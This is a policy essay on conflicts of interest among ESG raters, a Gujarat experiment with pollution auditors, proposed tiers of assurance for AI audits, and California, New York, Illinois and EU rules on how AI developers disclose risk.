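ESG agencies earn most of their revenue from investors, so they should have little reason to please the companies they rate. Credit agencies, by contrast, earn fees from the companies whose debt they rate. In 2019, two credit agencies bought into the ESG ratings business. Moody's bought a majority stake in Vigeo Eiris, and S&P bought the ESG ratings arm of RobecoSAM.

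Li, Lou and Zhang (2024), in *Do Commercial Ties Influence ESG Ratings?*, compared more than 25,000 ratings from before and after these purchases. They found that the two raters became more generous to companies that were already paying the raters' new owners for credit ratings. The increase was about 17% of a standard deviation, enough to move a typical company from the 50th percentile to roughly the 57th. It was larger for companies that did more credit business with the owner, and smaller for companies with more transparent disclosures, perhaps because outsiders could more easily spot an inflated rating.

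The ratings got worse at predicting later ESG news about the companies. This is evidence against the more innocent explanation that credit analysts learn good things about their clients in private and pass them on, since better information should have improved the predictions. Moody's and S&P denied inflating scores on purpose and pointed to their safeguards, according to The Business Times' *Credit ratings clients of Moody's, S&P had better ESG scores*.

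Shared ownership may have a similar effect. Tang, Yan and Yao (2025), in *The Determinants of ESG Ratings*, studied KLD, a rating agency whose parent company is publicly traded. KLD gave higher ratings to companies that shared a large shareholder with it. Other agencies didn't, and the companies with high initial ratings tended to have worse ESG performance later. The study covers one agency in the early years of the market, so its findings may not apply widely.

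In this case, disagreement between raters helped reveal the bias. If every agency had belonged to the same owner, they might have agreed more and the bias would have been harder to find.

Groups that grade AI companies don't sell their grades, but they can have other ties to the companies. SaferAI, for instance, helped write G42's safety framework and then scored it above those of Meta and Google DeepMind. Even if SaferAI scored every criterion honestly, a framework written with its help would naturally include what SaferAI looks for. Readers can at least check the score against SaferAI's published reasons.

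### Past scores that changed

Investors can judge a rater by its record if the record stays fixed. Berg, Fabisik and Sautner (2021), in *Is History Repeating Itself?*, found that Refinitiv had changed its past scores. They compared two copies of its scores for 2011 to 2017, downloaded in September 2018 and September 2020. Between the two downloads, Refinitiv had announced a new scoring method and applied it to past years. The median score was 18% lower in the second copy, and the median environmental score was 44% lower. Only 70% of the companies in the top tenth were the same in both.

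Applying a new method to old data is defensible because it keeps scores comparable over time. Refinitiv's new method gave companies zero instead of half marks on some metrics they didn't report, which helps explain why scores fell.

However, the rewritten scores made sustainable investing look more profitable. In the original data, companies with better environmental and social scores did not earn higher stock returns afterwards. In the rewritten data, companies with scores one standard deviation higher had returns 0.94 percentage points higher per year. Investors could not have used the rewritten scores to earn this extra return, because those scores did not exist at the time.

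Berg, Fabisik and Sautner suspect a commercial motive, since investors choose raters partly by how well their scores predict returns. The pattern is suggestive but doesn't prove intent, because successful companies may have reported more metrics and so lost fewer points under the new rule.

Refinitiv also changed past scores without announcing it. Between 9 February and 23 March 2021, 86% of the scores for 2011 to 2017 changed, although Refinitiv had altered the underlying data for only 6% of companies. Most of these changes were small, and some may have followed automatically from corrections to other companies' data, because Refinitiv scores companies by rank against their peers. A spokesperson rejected the study's claim, according to Wealth Professional's *Should investors watch out for ESG data revisionism?*. In January 2021, Refinitiv began offering an additional subscription to point-in-time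 data, which preserve scores as they stood on a given date.

AI graders can avoid this problem cheaply by publishing dated editions and leaving the old ones online.

### An experiment with pollution auditors

Some of the best evidence on how to make auditors more honest comes from the Indian state of Gujarat. Since 1996, highly polluting plants there have had to hire a private auditor, who measures their pollution three times a year and reports to the state regulator. Auditors needed certification, could audit the same plant for no more than three years in a row and could lose their certificates for false reports. But each plant chose and paid its own auditor. Plants paid about 24,000 rupees on average, although a proper audit of a textile plant, the most common type, cost roughly 40,000, so some auditors were presumably skipping measurements.

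Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013), in *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, tested a different system with the regulator's help. They took 473 plants and randomly chose about half of them for a two-year trial with four changes:

- **Assignment:** The researchers assigned each plant an auditor at random.
- **Payment:** A central fund paid the auditor a flat 45,000 rupees, which covered the cost of the work and a small profit.
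- **Checks:** Engineering colleges made unannounced visits to repeat a random 20% of the auditors' readings, usually within a couple of weeks.
- **Rewards for accuracy:** In the second year, the more accurate half of the auditors earned 52,500 rupees per audit, the next quarter earned 40,000 and the least accurate quarter earned 35,000.

Towards the end of the second year, the colleges also repeated readings at plants under the old system, without warning the auditors. The table shows the share of readings within the legal limit, calculated from the researchers' estimates:

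| | Old system | New system |
|---|---|---|
| According to the repeat readings | 56% | 62% |
| According to the auditors | 85% | 67% |
| Gap | 29 points | 5 points |

The new system cut false reports of compliance by about 80%. Some auditors worked under both systems at the same time, and the results held when the researchers compared each auditor's reports across the two systems. The improvement therefore came from the new incentives rather than from more honest auditors joining the trial.

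Under the old system, auditors often reported plants as just within the limit. For particles in boiler smoke, 73% of their readings fell between 75% and 100% of the limit, compared with 19% of the repeat readings. The new system made this less common, but auditors still put 39% of readings in that range, while the colleges found only 14% there.

Pollution itself fell by 0.21 standard deviations, mostly at the dirtiest plants. Duflo and colleagues think these plants feared penalties because the regulator would now get more reliable reports. The plants had good reason to fear this, since the regulator had cut off electricity or water to about 10% of the plants in the year before the study.

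The experiment tested the four changes as a package, so it can't show which of them mattered most. The researchers argue that each would be weak alone, and an example from AI shows why. Suppose an evaluator could win $1 million of extra work by softening a report, and an independent team rechecks 20% of reports and always spots a softened one. Honesty pays only if exposure would cost the evaluator more than $5 million. But if companies can't choose their evaluators, a softened report wins no extra work, and even rare checks are enough to deter softening.

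Some parts of the Gujarat system would be harder for AI evaluators to copy. The auditors and the colleges measured the same pollutants with the same methods, while AI testers still disagree about what counts as a harmful answer. Gujarat also had dozens of audit firms to choose from. Rechecking results would be easier in AI, though, because a second team can test an identical copy of a model, whereas a factory's emissions vary from day to day.

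### What an AI audit needs

Raji, Xu and colleagues (2022) argue in *Outsider Oversight* that when nobody clearly defines what an audit covers, as often happens with ESG, companies can use it to approve what they already do. The AI investor Kai-Fu Lee had drawn the opposite lesson in 2021, citing ESG as evidence that audits might work better than regulation. *Outsider Oversight* reviews audits in fields ranging from children's toys to nursing homes and identifies five conditions that matter: scope, independence, access, standards and transparency. If the audited company picks and pays the auditor, sets the questions and limits what happens afterwards, the audit may be no better than a self-assessment.

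**Scope** means asking a precise question about the right target. "Is there bias?" is too vague, but "Does this advertising platform break a particular housing law?" can be answered. Even a precise test can miss the main problem. Raji and colleagues note that NIST, the American standards agency, regularly tested facial recognition systems for years without measuring how error rates differed between demographic groups. NIST later found that some groups were up to 100 times more likely than white men to be misidentified.

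Outside testing of AI has a similar gap. Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026) reviewed the field as of December 2025 in *Frontier AI Auditing* and found that testers mostly examined what models can do, and sometimes how they tend to behave, but paid much less attention to how companies make safety decisions. A tester might correctly conclude that a company's best-known product is safe while the company's staff use a riskier model the tester has never seen.

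**Independence** depends mainly on who selects and pays the auditor. Raji and colleagues cite the Gujarat experiment as evidence on payment, although it changed more than how auditors were paid. They also cite research on American car inspections, which found that testing stations that could sell drivers other services were more likely to pass cars that broke emissions limits. Requiring clients to change auditors regularly has had mixed results, because a new auditor is less attached to the client but also knows less about it.

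AI companies still choose their own evaluators. Brundage and colleagues found that evaluators depend on the companies' goodwill for access and sometimes for money, and that companies can influence when an assessment happens, what it covers and what the evaluator publishes.

Every third-party audit scheme that Raji and colleagues examined gave auditors access, except in AI. At the end of 2025, most outside evaluators of AI models had only the access of an ordinary user. Government institutes in Britain and the United States had more, and their pre-release tests found problems that developers then fixed.

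**Standards** cover who may act as an auditor and how they must work. In the schemes that Raji and colleagues surveyed, outside auditors needed accreditation whenever the company could choose and pay them. AI evaluators have no established equivalent and usually work under confidential contracts whose terms vary from job to job.

**Transparency** means that the results reach people who can act on them. HireVue, which sells AI hiring tools, commissioned an audit and publicized the results itself, but it made people sign a confidentiality agreement before they could read the report. System cards for leading models have also omitted important details of outside tests, sometimes including the tester's name.

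Companies have started to do better on some of these conditions. The Future of Life Institute credits OpenAI with strong outside testing and Anthropic with a commitment to third-party audits. In its 2026 survey, the institute asked companies six questions about outside testing before release. Its reviewers still found that safety frameworks sometimes lack "genuinely independent audits".

### Audits with graded levels of assurance

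Brundage and colleagues propose that private auditors both check AI companies' claims and test their systems, using information that the public can't see. Each audit would state one of four levels of assurance:

| Level | Typical work | What it can catch | What it can miss | Rough cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1: Limited | A few weeks or months on one system, with some internal information | Dangerous abilities that standard tests reveal | Gaps between documents and practice | $300,000 to $600,000 |
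| 2: Moderate | Months of work with internal records, staff interviews and deeper access to systems | Careless practice and cherry-picked results | Problems outside the sample and sophisticated fraud | $1 million or more |
| 3: High | Several years, with access to all models and decisions | Most concealment, including large secret training runs | Tampering with the monitoring itself | Several million dollars a year |
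| 4: Very high | Continuous checks by several teams, with unannounced inspections and tests of hardware | Deliberate deception, even on a fairly small scale | Entirely new ways of cheating | Several million dollars a year |

They recommend that all companies near the frontier meet level 1 and that the most advanced soon meet level 2. In January 2026, they considered level 3 very difficult and level 4 infeasible.

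Level 1 resembles limited assurance on a sustainability report. A typical conclusion would be that the auditors found no evidence of a certain dangerous ability in three weeks of testing. The auditors would largely trust what the company told them, and Brundage and colleagues acknowledge that some other fields wouldn't call this an audit. They say that METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, provided one of the first examples of Level 1 when it reviewed Anthropic's report on sabotage risks.

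Level 2 would be a much bigger improvement for readers. An auditor with samples of testing logs could often tell whether a company never ran a test or ran it and withheld the result, which readers of a system card can't do. The auditor would also repeat some of the company's tests and check that the model it examined is the one customers use.

The proposal's weak point is that companies could still pay their own auditors at levels 1 and 2, the two closest to practical, because it requires money from a source other than the audited company only from level 3. Levels 1 and 2 would have other safeguards, such as disclosure of conflicts of interest at level 1 and waiting periods at level 2 for staff who move between auditors and AI companies. Gujarat's old system also had safeguards, and they failed while plants chose and paid their auditors. AI evaluators may behave better, since several are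 non-profits with a reputation to protect, but it would be sensible to pay auditors from a central fund and assign them independently from the start. Brundage and colleagues call for urgent work on other ways to pay auditors.

Some of the paper's authors work for organisations that could perform these audits, including METR, Apollo Research and UL Solutions. They know the work well, but their employers could gain from more demand for audits.

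### Objections to AI audits

Few people have the skills to audit a leading AI company, and many of them already work for one. Brundage and colleagues suggest that a lead auditor could hire specialists in areas such as biology or security, and that an accreditation programme could help the profession grow. It is somewhat encouraging that existing auditors in Gujarat did much better work when their incentives improved. But incentives can't quickly create expertise, and assigning auditors at random helps little if only two or three teams are qualified.

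Deep access also creates a security risk. Thieves have stolen research secrets from at least two leading AI companies, and every auditor with access to a model's weights adds another way for them to leak. Companies in other industries manage similar risks by letting a few auditors read sensitive material on site or on monitored devices. Software can also let outsiders run tests without seeing the model. Anthropic and the UK AI Security Institute have tried this, but only on small systems that weren't in commercial use.

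A company might exaggerate the risks of giving auditors access to avoid scrutiny. Brundage and colleagues want auditors to draw a negative conclusion when a company refuses access without a good reason, as financial auditors can. Withholding information would then count against a company more than it does now, because an auditor knows exactly what it asked for and didn't get.

A single audit is a modest expense for the largest AI companies, but they release and update models often. Level 1 audits of four models a year would cost $1.2 million to $2.4 million. If audits stay voluntary, careful companies will bear an expense that careless ones avoid, which is why Brundage and colleagues want most of the industry to take part.

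The hardest objection to answer is that outside verification can give false comfort. Enron and Wirecard both had auditors before their frauds came to light, yet many people still believe a clean audit rules out fraud. An AI company could advertise a three-week check as proof that its model is safe, and the check's findings could be out of date as soon as the company changed a filter or gave the model a new tool.

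Brundage and colleagues propose that each audit state its level and assumptions, and expire when those assumptions no longer hold. They also want policymakers to set up a non-profit body to supervise auditors under government-approved standards, as the United States did for financial auditors after Enron. Clear labels would help expert readers most, since customers may see only the word "audited" in an advertisement. Auditors could reduce this problem by writing contracts that require any company mentioning an audit to state the audit's level, its date and the model version it covered.

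## What do disclosure laws require, and what would they catch?

Most of the standards and audits that researchers have proposed for AI companies are voluntary. But California and the European Union now require developers of the most powerful models to report on how they manage severe risks, and New York and Illinois will do so from January 2027. These laws would catch a company that lies about a dangerous model, but they are weaker against one that reports selectively or makes promises too loose to break.

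### The three state laws

The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025), known as SB 53, took effect on 1 January 2026. It applies to "frontier developers", meaning companies that train a model with more than 10²⁶ computing operations. Most of its duties apply only to large frontier developers, defined as those with revenue above $500 million in the previous year.

A large developer must publish a safety framework and follow it. The framework must describe how the company approaches ten matters, including danger thresholds, outside testing and the security of model weights. With each new model, the company must also publish summaries of its risk assessments under the framework, their results and the extent of outsiders' involvement. It can include all of this in a system card. The company also regularly sends the state's Office of Emergency Services confidential summaries of its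 risk assessments for models it uses internally.

SB 53 covers only "catastrophic risk", which means a foreseeable risk that a model will contribute to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in damage, in a single incident. The incident must also involve the model helping with a weapon, acting without real human oversight in a cyberattack or serious crime, or escaping control. A false claim about sycophancy or racial bias would usually fall outside the law.

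New York's RAISE Act is now very similar to California's law, because the New York State Senate's *S. 8828* replaced the act's original text with one modelled on California's. However, New York requires companies to describe their practices "in detail" and report critical safety incidents within 72 hours, compared with 15 days in California. A new office in New York's Department of Financial Services can also add reporting requirements.

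The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* (SB 315) adds a yearly independent audit, the first required by a state law, according to Levi, Ridgway and colleagues (2026) in *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law*. The auditor and the company cannot have a financial interest in each other, and the auditor's pay cannot depend on the findings. But the company still chooses and pays the auditor, as polluting plants did under Gujarat's old system. Most of the law takes effect in January 2027, and the framework and audit duties follow a year later, according to the law firm Wilson Sonsini (2026).

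| Law | Main duties | In force | Maximum penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| California SB 53 | Framework, risk summaries, incident reports | January 2026 | $1 million per violation |
| New York RAISE Act | The same, in more detail | January 2027 | $1 million, then $3 million for each later violation |
| Illinois SB 315 | The same as California, plus a yearly audit | January 2027; framework and audit in January 2028 | $1 million, then $3 million for each later violation |
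| EU AI Act | Testing, risk reduction, documentation, incident reports | August 2025; enforcement since August 2026 | 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher |

All three states also ban materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk. The ban covers smaller frontier developers too, but the laws set a fine only for large ones. Only each state's attorney general can sue for these penalties.

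### The EU AI Act

The EU sets extra duties for general-purpose models with "systemic risk". It presumes this risk when training takes more than 10²⁵ operations, a tenth of the American threshold, and sets no minimum revenue for providers. *Article 55*, as published by activeMind.legal, requires providers of these models to test them with "standardised protocols and tools reflecting the state of the art". Providers must also assess and reduce systemic risks and report serious incidents to the EU's AI Office.

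A company can show that it complies with the Act by following the voluntary Code of Practice or in another way. The Code is more specific than the Act. For example, the European Commission's *Risk responsibility allocation in the EU GPAI Code of Practice* (2026) explains that a company must decide who oversees risk, who owns it, who supports and monitors its management, and who provides assurance. The company's safety framework must describe this division.

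These duties have applied since August 2025, but the Commission could enforce them only from 2 August 2026. It can now demand documents, get access to models for testing, order changes and impose fines (Wilson Sonsini, 2026). A company with annual revenue of $20 billion could be fined up to $600 million, which is 600 times California's maximum for one violation.

The Commission has started by requesting information. The AI Office sent its first formal requests on 24 August, according to Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*. Since then, the office has asked OpenAI and Anthropic how many safety incidents they had and what they changed afterwards, according to *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026). The newsletter also summarises an open letter which complains that the most demanding duties rest on companies' own declarations. The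 letter calls on the EU to develop the capacity to check claims such as test results.

The EU AI Office may not have enough staff to supervise general-purpose models. The EU's evaluation unit had 36 staff when enforcement began, according to *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team* (Stan, 2026). Lawfare's *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* cites a recommendation of at least 160 staff for this supervision by 2030.

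### How long do disclosure duties last?

The EU's experience with sustainability reporting suggests that a disclosure law can shrink before most companies have complied with it. The Corporate Sustainability Reporting Directive, which the EU adopted in 2022, would eventually have covered about 50,000 companies. The first group reported in 2025. That February, the Commission proposed removing most companies from the directive, and in April the EU postponed the next groups' reporting by two years.

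The Omnibus I law of 2026 then limited the duty to companies with more than 1,000 employees and more than €450 million in turnover. Most of the companies it exempted had never filed a report under the directive, so legislators had little evidence of how useful their reports would have been.

The largest companies still have to report, though, and the EU's separate rules for ESG raters took effect on schedule. Rules for a few large companies may therefore last longer than rules for tens of thousands, because fewer businesses complain about the cost. This is mildly encouraging for AI safety laws, which cover only a handful of developers, although those developers have plenty of money for lobbying.

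Legislators have already weakened the American AI laws. An analysis by the California State Assembly shows that SB 53 originally had a maximum fine of $10 million and no exception for misleading statements made reasonably and in good faith. In New York, Governor Hochul signed the RAISE Act in December 2025 but objected that it imposed broad duties "without adequate specificity", according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026). The replacement text she signed in March 2026 cut the maximum fines from $10 million and $30 million to $1 million and $3 million, as Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act* explains.

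The EU has also weakened its AI rules, but mostly not those for general-purpose models. An amending law took effect on 27 July 2026, according to CADE's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Regulation enters into force* (2026). It delays the rules for high-risk uses of AI, such as hiring, until December 2027, and those for AI in regulated products until August 2028, according to the consultancy EY. The duties for general-purpose models went ahead, and the AI Office gained powers.

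In the United States, the main threat to the state laws comes from the federal government. In November 2025, Republicans in Congress tried to stop states from enforcing their AI laws (Quinlan, *GOP lawmakers try again to preempt state enforcement of AI laws*, 2025). The next month, President Trump signed an executive order telling federal agencies to challenge state laws that stood in the way of a "minimally burdensome national standard" (Davis Wright Tremaine, *New York Enacts RAISE Act for AI Transparency Amid Federal Preemption Debate*, 2025). EPIC, a privacy group, argues that neither a president nor an agency can erase state laws (Broadband Breakfast, *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI Laws*, 2026).

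Congress can override these state laws, and the text of SB 53 allows for this. A draft bill from June 2026 would have overridden them for three years, according to Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026). In exchange, it would have required audits of OpenAI, Anthropic, xAI and Google DeepMind twice a year. House Democrats rejected it within hours, according to Tech Times' *Federal AI Regulation Bill Freezes State Consumer Protections for Three Years* (2026). Democrats have since won both chambers of Congress. Judging by that draft, a federal law might replace the state rules with ones that are stricter in some respects.

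### General law against misleading claims

Companies that exaggerate can also break older laws. The Federal Trade Commission (FTC) can act against claims likely to mislead reasonable consumers about something that matters to their choices. It also expects a company to have a reasonable basis for a factual claim before making it. The Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) enforces similar rules on claims to investors.

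Both agencies have used these powers against false claims about AI. In March 2024, two investment advisers, Delphia and Global Predictions, paid a total of $400,000 to settle SEC charges that they had misrepresented their use of AI. In 2025, the FTC acted against Workado, which advertised its tool for detecting AI-written text as 98% accurate. According to the FTC, the tool was 53% accurate on general text in independent testing, because it had been built for academic writing.

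A 2024 Texas case involved a figure closer to an alignment metric. Pieces Technologies sold hospitals an AI system that summarised patients' records, and advertised a "severe hallucination rate" below one in 100,000. The state's attorney general alleged that this figure was probably inaccurate. Pieces denied wrongdoing but agreed to explain how it defines and calculates any such figure it advertises.

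Regulators can treat safety claims in sustainability reports the same way. After a dam owned by the mining company Vale collapsed in 2019 and killed 270 people, the SEC alleged that Vale had obtained safety certificates dishonestly and then reassured investors, partly through its sustainability reports. Vale paid $55.9 million to settle the case in 2023.

These cases mostly involved claims that someone could check. Courts usually treat statements such as "we care deeply about safety" as puffery, meaning praise too vague for reasonable people to rely on. "Our model is safe" might also count as puffery, depending on the context. "Our model is 99% safe" implies a test, and "safer than our last model" implies a comparison. Both are riskier for the company because a regulator could ask for the evidence.

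General law also has gaps. It protects customers and investors, but not officials who rely on a system card when deciding whether to regulate a model. Regulators tend to act after a product is on sale, which is late if the risk is a catastrophe.

### Four test cases

Imagine that a company tests whether its new model can help someone make a biological weapon. It could mislead the public in four ways:

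- **False result:** The model gave dangerous help on 40 of 1,000 requests, but the company reports four.
- **Weak test:** The company correctly reports four, but it made only one attempt at each request, in English.
- **Withheld result:** The model did well on one test and badly on another, and the company publishes only the first.
- **Vague framework:** The company promises to take "appropriate measures" if risks become "unacceptable", and then releases the model without changing anything.

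The table shows whether each law would catch the company, and on what wording.

| Case | California | New York | Illinois | EU AI Act |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| False result | Yes: "materially false or misleading" | Yes: same wording | Yes: same wording, and an auditor may find it | Yes, if the Commission requests the figure: "incorrect" |
| Weak test | Only if the company overstates what it shows: "misleading" | Same as California | Same as California | Probably: "reflecting the state of the art" |
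| Withheld result | Yes, if the test was "pursuant to" the framework | Same as California | Same, and an auditor may find it | Yes, if the Commission requests it: "incomplete" |
| Vague framework | Probably not: "describes how" | Perhaps: "describes in detail how" | Probably not, but an auditor may criticise it | Partly: must "assess and mitigate" risks anyway |

The false result is the easiest case. The state laws excuse a false statement only if the company made it in good faith and it was reasonable in the circumstances, which would be hard to argue if the company itself recorded 40. EU law covers this case less directly. The European Commission can fine a company for giving "incorrect, incomplete or misleading" information in response to its requests, but this power doesn't extend to everything in a public system card.

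Someone still has to discover the lie. California and Illinois forbid companies to punish certain safety staff for reporting violations, so the person who ran the test could report it. New York's amended act has no such protection. Illinois auditors may also see the original records, because the law gives them access to all materials reasonably necessary for the audit.

The EU and the states differ most on the weak test. A company in California has to summarise assessments conducted "pursuant to" its own framework, so it can comply by running a poor test that its framework allows. It would be in trouble only if it claimed more than the test could support, as Workado allegedly did. An Illinois auditor would check whether the company complied with the law, which doesn't set a quality standard for tests.

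The EU does set a standard, "state of the art", but it is hard to apply while experts disagree about how to test models. The Commission could easily object to a method that every competitor had abandoned. It would have more trouble objecting to o3's virology test, because the test's developer had not yet recommended the harder format when OpenAI published the result.

Whether the laws would catch the withheld result depends on how the company classifies the second test. If it ran both tests under its framework, all three states require it to summarise both. But if it calls the second test exploratory research, the duty may not apply. A prosecutor could still argue that publishing only the good result was misleading. National Law Review's *New York's RAISE Act* (2026), written before the amending bill appeared, described the act as also banning misleading omissions. The final text doesn't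 mention omissions, so the prosecutor's argument is weaker than it might have been.

The state laws use broader wording for risks from internal use. The company must send officials a summary of "any" assessment of these risks, even one that isn't part of its framework. Outsiders don't see these summaries.

The states also let companies redact published documents to protect trade secrets or security, but they must describe the kind of information they removed and why. Readers can therefore see that something is missing, which they can't do when a company leaves a test out of its summary.

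Securities law makes a similar distinction. In *Macquarie v. Moab* (2024), the US Supreme Court held that silence alone does not violate a central anti-fraud rule, but a half-truth can. The Court compared a child who doesn't mention eating a whole cake with one who admits only to having had dessert. Similarly, a company that publishes nothing about biological risk is silent, but one that publishes its good result as "the results of our biological testing" is telling a half-truth.

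A vague framework is the hardest problem for these laws to catch. All three states can fine a company for breaking its own framework, but a promise to take appropriate measures is almost impossible to break. The words "in detail" in New York's law give the attorney general some basis for objecting to such a promise, though no court has decided how much detail is enough. EU law depends less on companies' promises, because companies must reduce systemic risks whatever they promise in their frameworks.

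In February 2026, the Midas Project, a watchdog group, alleged that OpenAI had violated California's SB 53 by releasing GPT-5.3-Codex without safeguards that its own framework required for models with high cybersecurity risk. OpenAI replied that the safeguards were necessary only if a model could also work independently for long periods, but it conceded that the framework's wording was ambiguous. That ambiguity made it harder to prove a violation, whether or not one occurred.

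The state laws do help expose promises that companies later weaken. A company could still drop a pledge to pause development, but if it makes a material change to its framework, it must publish the new version and a justification within 30 days.

### A duty to list every test

Legislators could deal with withheld results more directly by requiring companies to list the tests they planned, ran, repeated or cancelled. A company could still keep a dangerous result confidential, but readers would know it existed.

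Medicine has a system like this, in which researchers must register many clinical trials before they begin and later report the results. Kaplan and Irvin (2015) studied large heart-disease trials funded by a US government institute. Among trials published before 2000, 17 of 30 found that the treatment worked. Among those published afterwards, when researchers had to register their main measure in advance, only 2 of 25 did. Other things also changed, including patients' standard care, so registration may not explain the whole drop. But one would expect a drop if researchers had previously been choosing their most favourable measure.

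A register also needs enforcement. DeVito, Bacon and Goldacre (2020) found that results were reported on time for only 41% of the clinical trials covered by a US reporting law, and the government had not fined anyone.

AI companies run far more tests than drug companies run trials, many of them automatically during training. A complete list would be huge and mostly useless. A more sensible list would cover tests of the released version and its last few predecessors, on any subject where the company makes a safety claim. Logging these tests would take little work because they already run on computers.

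A company could evade the duty by running a test informally first and registering it only if the model did well. Auditors could look for this by comparing the register with a sample of computer logs. New York may not need a new law to begin, because its new office can already consider further reporting requirements that would improve safety and transparency.

### Rules for the raters

The EU's 2024 regulation on ESG ratings requires agencies to publish their methods and state whether a rating measures risks to the company, the company's effects on the world, or both. An agency that combines environmental, social and governance scores must disclose the weight of each. Supervisors may not interfere with a rating's content or method, but they can fine an agency up to 10% of its yearly turnover for breaking the rules.

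The regulation therefore does little to make raters agree, but it helps customers find out why they disagree. Its conflict-of-interest rules have a gap, because they bar an ESG rater from selling credit ratings or consulting itself but allow another company in the same group to sell them. Moody's and S&P had roughly this arrangement when Li and colleagues found that the ESG raters in both groups favoured their own group's credit clients.

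The regulation does not cover most groups that grade AI companies, because it exempts non-profits that publish ratings for non-commercial purposes. Requiring these groups to get a licence would be excessive for now, because they are small, they give their work away, and the companies they criticise could put pressure on a licensing authority.

A short list of disclosures would be more proportionate. Each group could publish its weights, the scores behind its grades, its funding and any work it has done for the companies it grades. The Future of Life Institute could release its reviewers' individual grades without names, so readers could see how much the reviewers disagreed. The case for binding rules would be much stronger if a group began charging AI companies for ratings or advice.

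### Arguments against disclosure duties

A common objection is that small developers can't afford to comply. The American laws largely avoid this problem through their $500 million revenue threshold. For a company at the threshold, the simplest audit that Brundage and colleagues propose would cost about 0.1% of revenue. An Illinois audit may cost more or less, since it checks compliance and doesn't have to test the model.

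The revenue threshold is also a problem because revenue is a poor guide to how dangerous a company's models are. A start-up with almost no revenue could raise billions from investors and train a very capable model. In California, it would have to publish little more than its website address, a way to contact it, and the model's release date, languages, types of output, and intended and restricted uses. The California Legislature acknowledged that smaller companies might one day pose catastrophic risks and that this could require further legislation.

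Critics also reasonably expect boilerplate, standard text that satisfies the law without informing readers. A lawyer can describe how a company "approaches" ten topics without revealing any decisions, and reuse the description every year. The Illinois law requires companies to provide machine-readable risk summaries, which should make copied text easier to spot. Requiring specific facts, such as the number of attempts per request, would do more to prevent boilerplate.

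The most serious objection is that penalties encourage companies to promise less. Suppose one company promises that outsiders will test every model, then skips one test to meet a deadline. Another promises only to "consider" outside testing and never does any. The first company could be fined up to $1 million in California, while the second has probably complied.

The ban on misleading statements can have a similar effect on what companies say voluntarily. An executive who speaks openly about catastrophic risk gives a prosecutor more to examine than one who avoids the subject. The good-faith exception reduces this danger, and fines of $1 million are unlikely to deter a company with billions in revenue from speaking openly. But they are also unlikely to stop a company from making a false claim if it expects to gain much more than that.

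Legislators can avoid some of this trade-off by requiring the same minimum from every company instead of enforcing whatever each one promises. Illinois does this with its audit, which a company must have even if its framework barely mentions outside checks. But legislators then have to choose the minimum themselves, and a detailed testing rule could soon be out of date. New York lets a specialist office add requirements over time, which is a sensible compromise if the office has enough expertise to use that power well.
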